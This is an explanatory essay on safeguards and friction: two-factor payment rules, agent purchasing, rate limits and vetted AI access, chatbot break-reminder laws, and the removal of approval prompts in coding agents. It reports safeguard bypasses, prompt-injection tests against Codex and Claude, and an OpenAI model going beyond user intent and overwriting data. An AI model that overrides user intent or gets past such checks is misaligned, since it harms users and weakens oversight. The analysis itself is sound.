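European law has required strong customer authentication for many electronic payments since 2020. A customer must provide two of three kinds of proof: something they know, such as a PIN; something they have, such as a phone; or a physical trait, such as a fingerprint. A thief who steals a card number from a shop's database has neither the phone nor the fingerprint. Approval for an online purchase also applies only to a particular amount and payee, so a thief who intercepts it cannot use it to pay someone else. Banks can skip the check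 for some payments, including small ones.

The *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025), from the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, found that card payments with an identity check were generally less prone to fraud than those without. Card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the law does not require the check and sellers often don't use it.

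The check probably explains only part of that difference. Payments to distant sellers differ from domestic ones in other ways, and criminals can use stolen cards where security is weakest. If they do, some of the fraud that the check prevents in Europe has moved elsewhere.

Fraud has also shifted within Europe, as criminals increasingly target payments exempt from two-factor authentication or trick customers into approving payments themselves. Total payment fraud rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, though this was still only about 0.002% of the value of all payments. The benefit of two-factor authentication was less clear for credit transfers, which move money directly between bank accounts. Customers bore about 85% of the €2.2 billion in credit transfer losses, mainly because of scams that persuaded them to send the money. These scams can succeed despite two-factor authentication,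 which can confirm who is paying but not whether they understand whom they are paying.

The comparison also leaves out honest customers who give up when they can't find their phone or a code fails to arrive. Without a reliable figure for these abandoned purchases, nobody can say whether the check pays for itself, but a shop can work out how many it could tolerate. Suppose the check cuts fraud losses from 0.2% of sales to 0.05%, and the shop makes a 10% profit on each sale. The saving is 0.15% of sales, which equals the profit on 1.5% of sales, so it would disappear if the check drove away that many. The shop could tolerate more if some of those customers came back later. Both fraud rates are invented, but the example shows why shops want exemptions for low-risk purchases even when they support the check in general.

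### When an agent pays and the user is away

Suppose an AI agent finds a cheap flight while its user is asleep. If it waits for the user to approve the payment, the fare may go up. If the user has given it their password and access to the codes on their phone, it can pass the two-factor check alone. But the check then doesn't show that the user approved the payment, and anyone who hijacked the agent could pass it too.

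Instead of passing an identity check at the moment of payment, the user could pass it in advance and set limits on what the agent may buy, such as one flight from a named airline for no more than €200 before Friday. Subscriptions already work in a similar way, because the customer approves the arrangement once and the company collects later payments without asking again. A hijacked agent could then waste no more than €200.

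Advance approval gives up some protection, because the user can't approve an exact price or flight that the agent hasn't found yet. ChatGPT Wallet keeps that protection by requiring a check such as a fingerprint for every purchase, so it can't buy anything while the user sleeps. Users could also bear the loss when an agent buys the wrong thing within an approved limit, just as customers already bear most of the losses from credit transfers they were tricked into approving.

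### Rate limits and identity checks on AI accounts

AI companies limit how many requests an account can make in a minute, an hour or a day. These rate limits restrict how much spam an account can produce and how often someone can try to get around the model's safeguards. They also share out scarce computing power, so a low limit does not necessarily mean that a company is worried about misuse.

In 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way to bypass the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and use it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic then trained a classifier, a smaller model that screens requests, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time (ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*). If one attempt in a hundred gets past such a classifier and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 20 attempts has an 18% chance of at least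 one success, and someone who makes 200 has an 87% chance. A patient attacker could still make 200 attempts under a cap of 20 a day, but they would take ten days instead of a few minutes, which would give the company more time to notice the suspicious requests and ban the account.

One reason to check identity is to stop a banned person from immediately opening another account. In April 2025, OpenAI introduced ID-based verification for organisations that use its developer interface. In IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025), an analyst named Litan said the system was simple but verified the organisation and not its individual users. An employee, or a thief with the company's access key, could therefore still misuse the model after the company passed the check.

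Anthropic sometimes asks users for identification, for example before giving them access to certain capabilities. According to its *Identity verification on Claude*, users need a physical government ID with a photo and may have to take a live selfie. The process usually takes less than five minutes. Anthropic may also ban users who are under 18. Age and identity checks often overlap, although a service that only needs to know whether someone is an adult doesn't need their name.

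### Vetted access to cyber and biological capabilities

Volume caps are poorly suited to preventing the most serious misuse of AI, because an attacker may need only one working method for breaking into a power company, and a would-be bioterrorist only a few good answers. In cybersecurity and biology, AI companies have started to limit the full abilities of their most capable models to people they have vetted.

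Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model and differ mostly in who can use them. Fable is open to anyone and has safeguards that block or limit risky work, while Mythos is for approved security teams and life scientists (Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*).

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, has three tiers, while OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has two. OpenAI doesn't list the evidence it wants from organisations in as much detail, but it may ask about their security work and how they plan to use the models.

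| Tier | Who can apply | What applicants must do | What they gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Verify their identity or business and describe their security work | Help with defensive work such as analysing malware and confirming vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Also prove their testing experience and confirm controls such as staff background checks | Help with authorised break-in tests and attack tools, for up to 75 users |
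| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Also show that they may test critical systems, in a review involving the US government | Help with testing systems such as power grids, for up to 25 users |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies and governments | Individuals must be 18 or over, have a paid plan, verify their identity and use a physical security key | Fewer refusals on some models, including GPT-6 Sol |
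| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Pass OpenAI's review of the organisation and its plans | Fewer refusals on stronger models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber |

The evidence Anthropic asks for before granting Red Team Access would be hard to fake in bulk. A testing firm can show a recognised accreditation or public credit for a recently discovered vulnerability. A smaller firm with neither must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and supply evidence such as a redacted report from a past job. A patient criminal could set up one such firm, but could not set up another each time Anthropic banned the last one.

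Approval does not remove every restriction. Anthropic forbids some activities in all tiers, including extortion and the mass destruction of data. OpenAI leaves the reduced refusals off until an approved user turns them on, and it doesn't let customers resell their access or build it into a public product. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval.

Both companies also try to stop criminals from stealing an approved account. OpenAI requires individuals to use a physical key with a login credential that nobody can copy to another device. If they can only sign in with a recovery key, they must wait 48 hours. Anthropic currently makes organisations in its lowest tier replace their access keys at least every seven days, and will stop allowing long-lived keys in that tier on 15 December 2026.

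Anthropic's first biology safeguards for Fable 5 were closer to a block. At launch, they sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model, Opus 5, because Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. An update in August 2026 reduced these diversions by about 85%, mostly by letting through everyday health and educational questions, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5 (Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026)). Anthropic has since opened a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved professionals access with looser biology safeguards.

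OpenAI admits only organisations to its biology programme. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks for proof of identity and affiliation, and for a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The organisation must name someone to watch for misuse by its staff and report any suspected cases to OpenAI within 24 hours. Making the organisation responsible for its users partly addresses Litan's criticism. Access to GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's specialised biology model, also requires approval, and a subscription alone is not enough, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*.

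### Privacy and the exclusion of legitimate users

Identity checks require every applicant to give up some privacy because a few might be dangerous. When Anthropic introduced its check, some users worried that the company would store their data or use it for other purposes, according to TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities*. Another company, Persona, holds the ID images for Anthropic, which can view them when necessary, for instance to review an appeal. Anthropic does not use the images to train models, but it may be legally required to disclose them.

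The work of security researchers and biologists may be more sensitive than their passports. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default to look for misuse, with exceptions for some customers. That data could include details of an unpatched vulnerability. Anthropic is developing a system that would run the same monitoring on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure.

Some legitimate researchers cannot get access at all. Neither company accepts individual applications for advanced offensive security work, which excludes independent researchers regardless of skill. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region, and its support staff can't override a failed verification. It also removed some individual users' access because of a fault in its verification process, and told them to reapply with no guarantee of approval. In a post titled *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing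 Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher said Anthropic had approved them instantly but OpenAI had repeatedly rejected them, even though the ID check had succeeded. One complaint isn't enough to tell how common this is, and neither company's programme description gives the share of qualified applicants it turns away.

Delays exclude people too. Anthropic aims to answer Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team Access applications in two weeks, but high demand has made Red Team Access reviews take even longer. A team responding to an attack can't wait that long, though it may get the lower tier in the meantime.

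A company that knows too little about its users may have to exclude more of them. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. ERP Today reported that Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not reliably verify nationality in real time. Better identity checks might have let American users keep their access, but they would have required collecting everyone's nationality, which would make it easier for a government to exclude people on that basis.

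### Whether the checks reduce misuse

There is little direct evidence that vetting reduces misuse of AI. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, the Japanese version of its application form for businesses, states that the checks, combined with other safeguards, should greatly reduce the risk of harm but won't prevent all misuse. Neither the form nor Anthropic's description of its cyber programme includes a measurement of this effect. When OpenAI launched the Daybreak tiers, it published a test of how often its models refused advanced security tasks (SiliconANGLE). That test can show how useful access is to approved users, but not how many attackers the vetting stopped.

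In 2026, Anthropic cut off a group of researchers after noticing activity that resembled bioweapons research (Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*). They had got around its geographic restrictions and hidden the purpose of their work, and Anthropic does not know whether they meant any harm. Monitoring their use of the model exposed them, which supports Litan's view that companies need to look at users' behaviour as well as their documents. Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares Anthropic's cyber programme to the rules that make banks identify their customers, learn what normal activity looks like and watch the riskiest customers more closely.

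A clear fall in misuse on one company's service would not prove that misuse had fallen overall. People whom one provider rejects can try another, an option open to the researcher whom Anthropic approved and OpenAI rejected. They can also use an open-weight model, which they can download and run on their own computers without an account, a cap or an identity check. Fraudsters similarly turned to payments that were exempt from Europe's two-factor check.

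How much vetting helps therefore depends on how far the restricted models are ahead of the alternatives. In June 2026, Anthropic expected models with the cyber abilities of its restricted Mythos Preview to become more common within six to 12 months, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing as Claude Mythos Preview Reaches 150 More Organizations*. If that is right, restricting such a model gives defenders perhaps a year to find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers have equally good tools. Defenders can use that time only if the vetting gives enough of them access.

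## Break reminders in long chatbot sessions

While rate limits and vetting mostly protect other people from an AI's user, break reminders are meant to protect users from their own overuse. For example, a teenager might open a chatbot for help with an essay and still be confiding in it at two in the morning.

The software usually starts a timer when a conversation begins and displays a reminder to take a break after a set time. If the user dismisses the reminder and continues, the timer restarts. A service can also display the reminder when the user seems distressed or dependent. This is less arbitrary than a timer, but the software has to infer the user's state of mind from their writing.

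Break reminders often appear alongside two other measures that work differently.

| Measure | What happens | What it is meant to change |
|---|---|---|
| Break reminder | A message suggests stopping, and the user can dismiss it | How long the user stays |
| "Not human" reminder | A message states that the user is talking to software | How the user thinks of the chatbot |
| Hard time limit | The chatbot stops responding until the next session or day | How long the user can stay |

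### What chatbot companies have introduced

ChatGPT began showing break reminders on 4 August 2025. After a short greeting, the message read, "You've been chatting for a while — is this a good time for a break?" (Kumar, 2025, *ChatGPT will soon remind you to take a break*). It had two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", neither of which closed the app. OpenAI said it would keep adjusting when and how the reminders appeared, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* (2025).

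OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it did not aim to hold people's attention but did look at whether they came back daily, weekly or monthly. A break reminder fits both statements, because a user who stops at midnight and returns the next morning still counts as a success.

In December 2024, Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, announced a notification for users who had spent an hour on the service. In the autumn of 2025 it limited under-18s to two hours a day of open-ended chat, then removed their access to it entirely in late November.

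### What the law requires

California's SB 243 (LegiScan, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) requires operators of companion chatbots to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours of continuing use, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. The law defines companion chatbots as AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to LexBlog.

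New York's law took effect earlier, on 5 November 2025 (Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025)). It covers users of all ages but does not require a break reminder. Under the official text in the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), operators of AI companions must tell users they are not communicating with a human. They must do so at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours if it continues, though the opening notice is required no more than once a day.

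China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China that imitate a person's character and way of communicating and provide continuing emotional interaction. According to City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation of the full text, providers must make clear that users are dealing with AI and remind them to watch their time whenever continuous use passes two hours. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence or addiction, providers must also use a pop-up or similar notice to say that the content comes from AI. The rules ban virtual partners and virtual relatives for minors and require providers to offer a minors' mode with time limits.

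| Law | Who is covered | What it requires | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, section 1702 | All users of AI companions | "Not human" notice at the start and at least every three hours | 5 November 2025 |
| California, SB 243 | Known minors using companion chatbots | Break and "not human" reminder at least every three hours | 1 January 2026 |
| China, interim measures | All users of emotional AI services | Reminder about time after every two hours, and an AI notice on signs of dependence | 15 July 2026 |
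| California, SB 1119 | Under-18s using companion chatbots | By default, one hour per session and two hours per day | 1 July 2027 |

None of these laws covers every chatbot, and it can be hard to tell whether they cover a general assistant. SB 243 excludes bots used *only* for purposes such as customer service or technical help, so an assistant that many people also use for company may well be covered. New York's law, according to Nelson Mullins, excludes systems used *primarily* for efficiency, research or technical assistance, so the maker of a general assistant has a better argument for exemption there. China's rules exclude work assistants and educational services unless they involve continuing emotional interaction.

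California has decided to replace its three-hour reminder. On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. OpenAI supported it (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026). The law deletes the reminder and, from 1 July 2027, sets the default limits in the table, which only a parent with a linked account can change (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). Operators must still give children usage reminders and periodic notices that they are talking to AI, but the law no longer says how often.

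The change could leave operators with no duty in the first half of 2027 to remind minors to take breaks. California laws usually take effect on 1 January of the following year unless they specify otherwise, and the section that deletes the old reminder requirement doesn't specify a later date.

Before the law passed, the industry group TechNet complained that the bill overlapped with SB 243, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026). Deleting the older duties removes much of that overlap.

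### How easily a session can stay under the limit

A three-hour reminder reaches only people who use a chatbot for that long without stopping. Suppose someone chats for two hours and 50 minutes, has dinner, then chats for the same time again. If dinner resets the timer, they see no reminder despite spending almost six hours with the chatbot. SB 243 does not define how long a gap must be before an interaction stops "continuing", so operators have some freedom to decide.

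SB 1119 deals with this by adding a daily limit of two hours. However, the limit covers only the companion chatbots under one operator's control, so a child who uses three companies' chatbots could spend six hours a day with them. The limits are meant for children, but an operator that does not determine its users' ages must apply them to everyone, and can lift them for a user only once it knows that the user is an adult. This protects children who lie about their age, but it could also cut an adult off mid-conversation until they prove their age.

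A hard limit that stops someone it was not meant to stop leaves them without help, as a mistaken refusal does. For example, a student who reaches the daily limit while revising for an exam cannot use the chatbot until the next day unless a parent has changed the setting.

### A pause before use and an interruption during it

There is little direct evidence on whether break reminders change how people use chatbots. The nearest evidence, from social media and gambling, suggests that when the friction appears may matter a great deal.

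In *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec*, Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023) studied an app that people install to control their own habits. When a user taps the icon for an app such as Instagram, one sec makes them wait a few seconds and then choose whether to open it. Over six weeks, 280 users gave up on 36% of their attempts to open these apps. They also made 37% fewer attempts in the sixth week than in the first. Together, these figures imply that app openings fell by more than half.

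The participants wanted to cut down and had installed an app to help them. The field data had no comparison group, so some of them might have cut down anyway. A separate experiment in the same paper tested the parts of the design. The option to back out had the largest effect, and the delay also helped, but a message encouraging reflection did not. Judged by these results, ChatGPT's reminder relied on the least effective part, because it asked a question without offering a button to end the session.

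TikTok's time-limit tool barely reduced teenagers' use of the app in the company's own test. The tool showed teenagers a prompt after a set amount of use, 60 minutes a day by default. Their average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, or 1.4%. NPR and Kentucky Public Radio reported the result in October 2024, using internal TikTok documents that Kentucky had failed to redact properly in its attorney general's lawsuit. According to the documents, TikTok judged the tool partly by whether it improved public trust through media coverage. TikTok objected that the lawsuit quoted its documents selectively, but it is hard to see how missing context would change the measured effect.

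Pop-up messages in gambling had similarly small effects on real customers. Auer, Malischnig and Griffiths (2014) studied an online slot machine site that began showing a message after 1,000 consecutive games. Fewer than 1% of the players who saw it stopped at that point. Auer and Griffiths (2015) compared the simple message with a rewritten one that addressed common false beliefs about gambling and stated how few people played that long. The share of sessions that ended immediately rose from 0.67% with the simple message to 1.39% with the rewritten one.

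Better wording doubled the effect, but almost 99% of sessions still continued. Laboratory experiments have tended to find larger effects. An earlier message might have worked better, because someone who has played 1,000 games in a row is unusually hard to stop.

Even a very small effect can justify friction that takes users little time. If a reminder takes two seconds to dismiss and ends 1.39% of sessions, about 72 people see it for each one who stops, and together they lose less than two and a half minutes. That delay would be worthwhile if the session that ended was doing serious harm, but the reminder would do little to protect the other 71 people.

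An interruption during a conversation may be weaker than one before an app opens, partly because the user would have to leave a question unanswered. A chatbot could partly avoid this by waiting for a natural stopping point, such as the end of a task, and offering to save the conversation for the next day. It could also do harm by arguing when the user decides to leave. China's rules require providers to let users leave easily and forbid them from prolonging the interaction to obstruct this. SB 1119 requires reasonable measures to stop chatbots from discouraging children from taking breaks.

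### Limits people choose and limits imposed on them

The comparison between one sec and TikTok cannot show how much of the difference came from timing and how much from choice. Users of one sec chose their friction and met it before they opened an app, while TikTok set the limit for its teenage users, who met it after an hour of use.

People are probably more likely to respect a limit they chose themselves. Someone who sets a one-hour limit in the morning has a reason to keep to it that evening, because it reflects their own judgement at a calmer moment. But voluntary limits, like ChatGPT's optional study mode, may miss the people who most need them, which is the usual argument for imposing limits on children.

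Imposed limits also have problems. In 2019, China limited minors to 90 minutes of online video games on most days. In *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*, Zendle and colleagues (2023) analysed more than seven billion hours of play from before and after the change. They found no credible evidence that heavy gaming became less common. Their data did not identify players' ages, so adults' play could have hidden a fall among children. Still, the result is a warning for California, since children can borrow an adult's account or move to a service that doesn't enforce the rule.

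For adults, a sensible compromise would be to ask early on whether they want a limit, and to make that limit slightly inconvenient to remove during a session. For example, a change could take effect only the next day. The results from the one sec app may not carry over to this design.

A company with millions of users could compare designs by randomly assigning people to no reminder, a simple reminder, a reminder with a button to end the session, or a limit they set themselves. It would need to count total use over several weeks, because a person who stops at midnight may make up the time the next day. It should also compare the reminder's effect in the first week with its effect later, since people may get used to it. Time alone would be a poor measure of success, because a person can spend as long learning Spanish as confiding in an imaginary partner. Researchers would also have to ask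 about sleep, loneliness and contact with other people.

### Can a "not human" reminder do harm?

In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, Bores, a New York legislator, argued that people can know they are using AI and still begin to treat it as a person. On this view, regularly reminding users that a chatbot is not human is useful because it interrupts a growing emotional attachment, even if it tells them nothing new.

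The public health researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo have argued that reminding users that a chatbot isn't human could hurt the people it is meant to protect. Someone may confide in a chatbot because they have nobody else to talk to. Telling them during a painful conversation that the chatbot isn't a person could make them feel more alone, and might discourage them from saying more when they most need help.

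Some evidence supports part of this argument. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, found that AI-written messages made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but that people felt less heard when they learned a message came from AI. However, participants learned something new from the label, whereas most users of a companion app already know they are talking to an AI, so repeated reminders may affect them less. The experiment also did not test whether a label makes lonely people worse off over time.

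Some of the comfort people get from long chatbot sessions may be harmful if it keeps them away from other people. In a four-week experiment with 981 people, researchers at MIT and OpenAI found that those who used ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end. Participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use rather than resulted from it. Even if heavy use is harmful, reminders may not reduce it.

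These users may also already know what the reminder tells them. In an earlier study of online posts by users of Replika, a companion app, Laestadius, Campos-Castillo and colleagues found people who knew that it was software but still felt responsible for its apparent needs. If attachment can survive that knowledge, a one-sentence reminder every three hours is unlikely to end it. The reminder may then do little good and, for the same reason, little harm to most people.

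The risk is probably greatest where the reminder depends on the user's emotional state. China's rules require a notice that the user is talking to an AI when the user shows signs of dependence, so the people most likely to see it are also those it could upset most. A New York operator has more flexibility because it can show the notice before the three-hour deadline instead of interrupting someone who has just described a crisis.

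Different wording could also reduce the risk. New York requires a statement that the user is not communicating with a human, but the requirement doesn't prevent operators from adding a suggestion to call a friend or a link to a helpline. When researchers changed the message in warnings about abuse material, more people clicked a help link, so these additions are worth testing. The test should include people who are already lonely and follow them for weeks, because a reminder that briefly makes someone sad might still lead them to call a friend, or might only lead them to use a different chatbot.

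## Commercial pressure to remove friction, and the rules that keep it

An effective break reminder shortens a session, and an effective approval request may leave a task unfinished. A company can see these effects immediately in the figures it uses to judge every other product change, but it has no record of the harm that friction prevents, such as an agent deleting a folder. Much of that harm would also have fallen on people outside the company, such as the targets of a fraudster's messages. A company can therefore gradually weaken its safeguards without anyone there deciding to take a risk.

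### Why a product test misses rare losses

Companies often decide whether to keep a feature by giving it to a random half of their users and comparing the two groups. Suppose a company tests a confirmation step this way for two weeks, and each group gives its agent 100,000 tasks. If users complete 90,000 tasks without the step and 89,000 with it, a gap of that size would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

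Now suppose that without the step the agent causes a $50,000 loss about once in every 100,000 tasks, and that the step prevents half of these losses. On average, the group without the step would have one such loss during the test, and the other group would have half a loss. There is a 37% chance that the group without the step would have no losses. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the company would have to run the test for almost two years.

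The step in this example is worth keeping because it prevents an average of $25,000 in losses per 100,000 tasks. If each abandoned task would have earned the company $1 and been worth another $5 to the user, the step costs the company and its users $6,000. Users' time, at eight cents per request, brings the total to about $14,000. But in the test, the company would see $1,000 in lost revenue and probably no benefit.

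A company can get better evidence of the harm friction prevents without waiting for accidents. It can plant fake dangerous actions, as Anthropic did with its 1,053 testers, and combine the share that people catch with an estimate of how often real ones occur. It can also count how often users reject an action that would have done damage. Someone still has to put a monetary value on the harm prevented, whereas lost sales are already measured in money.

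### Twitter's extra step before a retweet

Before the 2020 US presidential election, Twitter added a step to slow the spread of misleading posts. From 20 October, users worldwide who pressed the Retweet button saw the window for writing a Quote Tweet, which shares a post with the user's own comment. If they left the comment blank, the post went out as an ordinary retweet. Twitter (2020) acknowledged that this added "some extra friction" and hoped it would make people consider why they were sharing something.

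In November, Twitter reported that retweets had fallen by 23% and Quote Tweets had risen by 26%. Total sharing fell by 20%, because Quote Tweets had made up only about 6% of shares before the change, judging by these figures. This is a large effect for a small obstacle, especially as extra clicks did not seem to deter people from bypassing browser warnings. People probably care less about any one retweet than about reaching a website they have chosen to visit.

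That November, Twitter dropped two of the other changes it had made for the election. It had stopped recommending posts that a user's contacts had liked, but this made no measurable difference to misinformation. It had also required an explanation for every trending topic in the "For You" tab in the United States. User reports about trends fell significantly, but Twitter dropped the requirement because it limited how many trends the company could show, which made the product less relevant to users.

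The extra step before a retweet lasted until 16 December. Twitter said the step had not added much context, since 45% of the additional Quote Tweets contained a single word and 70% had fewer than 25 characters. These figures are a good reason to doubt that people were reflecting on what they shared. They have no bearing on the benefit Twitter had claimed in November, that less sharing overall meant less sharing of misleading information. Twitter sold advertising, so it had a financial interest in activity on the site, but it did not give that as a reason for removing the step.

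Less sharing is a weak safeguard if accurate news slows down as much as false news. In *Sharing News Left and Right*, Ershov and Morales (2024) studied more than 160,000 tweets by US news outlets from around the time of the change. Retweets fell by more than 15% on average. They fell no more for outlets with a poor record for accuracy than for the others, and possibly less. The fall was about 20% for liberal outlets and 5% for conservative ones. Visits from Twitter to the outlets' websites also fell, again more for liberal outlets.

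Ershov and Morales conclude that conservative users were more likely to ignore the prompt. Twitter introduced it for everyone at once, so there was no comparison group, and events around the election could have affected which news people shared. But they found a similar pattern in college football, where politics should matter much less. Tweets by teams in mostly Republican counties lost fewer retweets than tweets by teams in Democratic ones.

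Ershov and Morales judge the policy a failure, and it did fail at its stated aim. Twitter's prompt before an offensive reply had a better chance of reducing harm because software chose which replies to interrupt. An AI company that adds the same pause to every action may also slow safe uses as much as dangerous ones, and the users it most wants to slow down may be the ones who ignore the pause.

### How Claude Code stopped asking by default

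Anthropic had better evidence than Twitter when it removed friction from its coding agent, because it had tested whether the friction worked. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* called asking before every file change and command "a safe default", but noted that this kept developers from starting a large task and walking away. The company then moved in stages from human approval to its automated action check.

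| Date in 2026 | Who got auto mode |
|---|---|
| 24 March | Team customers who chose it, as an early preview |
| 10 July | Any Claude Code user who chose it |
| 14 August | New Claude Code sessions on individual and Team plans, by default |
| Late October | New sessions in most Claude apps on those plans, by default |
| By early December | New sessions in the latest version of Claude Code for the terminal and the VS Code editor, by default on any plan |

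Users can still switch back to approving actions themselves, and an organisation can turn auto mode off for its staff.

Before the default changed, many users had already stopped reviewing actions. Anthropic reported that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and that 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. The share of users who had written their own rules to allow such commands was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, and many of these rules were very broad. Users approved 93% of requests in Anthropic's March figures and 97% by August. The increase may mean that users were reading less carefully or that the agent was proposing fewer bad actions.

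On one reading, Anthropic removed a safeguard that had already stopped working. If a quarter of sessions went unreviewed, and users in the rest did no better than Anthropic's testers, users would have blocked only about one dangerous command in ten, far fewer than the automated check. Anthropic also made auto mode the default for its own staff, so it accepted the same risk it was asking customers to take. It stopped charging subscribers for the computing the check uses, which removed one reason to bypass it. The company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant permission requests were pushing its engineers to turn off permission checks altogether.

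The change can also be read as a commercial gain. Among Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode, its users submitted about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). In *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) called human review "the bottleneck" once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Removing that bottleneck lets customers give the agent more work, which gives them a reason to pay for more use. Anthropic described no experiment behind the 25% figure, so it doesn't show how much auto mode itself increased output. Developers who adopted auto mode may already have been more productive, and more code changes don't always mean better software.

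Both readings can be right. The evidence that manual approval was failing is strong, but Anthropic compared the automated check only with its existing approval requests, not with fewer or clearer ones. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, better requests cut unsafe approvals by more than half. Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers judge agents mainly by speed, accuracy and throughput, and treat human oversight as a separate matter. A company that lets its requests become tedious and uninformative can later point to careless answers as a reason to drop them. Still, better requests would have had to raise the testers' catch rate more than sixfold to match the automated check.

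The new default may also miss the people who would benefit most. Users who had already chosen a different default kept it, though they might see a single prompt inviting them to switch. Someone who had set Claude Code to bypass every check could decline and keep bypassing them. But a careful developer who had never changed the setting was moved to auto mode and stopped seeing requests they had been reading. Anthropic would need to measure how many people came from each group to know whether the change made users safer overall.

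Some friction remains for particularly dangerous actions. According to Anthropic's documentation, even in auto mode Claude Code stops before running a recognised command to delete a critical folder, and before any action the user has placed under an "ask" rule. Anthropic also designed the check never to approve sending code or passwords to an outside destination. To do that, users must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

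### More autonomy for OpenAI's agents

OpenAI offers a similar automated check, called Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare how well the two products resist prompt injection. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded with Auto-review and 19.03% with Codex's full-access mode. Auto-review therefore stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The test is weaker evidence of what auto mode adds, because the Claude models resisted almost every attack even with permission checks bypassed. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results.

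OpenAI has also reduced the cautionary instructions it gives its models. It deployed earlier models with extra prompts telling them to avoid overwriting users' data. It trained GPT-5.6 to take this care without those prompts, while making it more autonomous. In a deliberately difficult test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83% for avoiding unwanted overwrites, down from 88% for GPT-5.5. The two models did equally well on a combined measure of finishing the task correctly and leaving the user's data intact. OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks, although this remained rare.

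In the same release, OpenAI tightened its safeguards against cyberattacks, which blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged that this would create friction for harmless users and promised to reduce it over time. Commercial pressure can therefore strengthen some safeguards while weakening others. A cyberattack could harm thousands of people and damage OpenAI's reputation, whereas an overwritten file usually harms one customer, who may blame themselves.

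### The race to let agents pay

ChatGPT Wallet currently requires the user to approve every purchase, but OpenAI plans to let users "delegate purchases entirely to their agent" within limits they set in advance, such as a maximum amount, a category or a period of time (Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). It says this will come with stronger safeguards, including biometric checks and clear records of what the user authorised.

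In June 2026, Visa and OpenAI announced plans to let agents eventually pay without a manual checkout each time. Users could set spending caps, restrict which shops an agent can use and decide when it must ask for approval, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Visa expects people to approve most purchases at first, because it will take time for them to trust agents with their shopping.

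The payments company MoonPay launched a wallet called PayBox in July that gives a Claude or ChatGPT agent money to spend. Users can limit purchases to less than $100 or ask for a notice before each one, but they don't have to do either (Fortune). A company that requires approval may lose customers if they prefer a wallet that never interrupts them.

Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, argues that requiring users to approve every purchase will not last and should not, because an agent that always has to ask is only a faster way to check out. The argument is convincing for groceries and other routine purchases, where a mistake costs little. It is weaker for a non-refundable flight, and Wagman would let users require the agent to ask before making that kind of purchase.

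Shops and airlines can also add friction by restricting AI agents. Amazon moved to block Meta's Muse agent from shopping on its site, and in November United Airlines announced limits on agents' access to its website and apps. These barriers may prevent some mistaken orders, but they also keep customers looking at the company's own pages and offers.

### When companies put friction back

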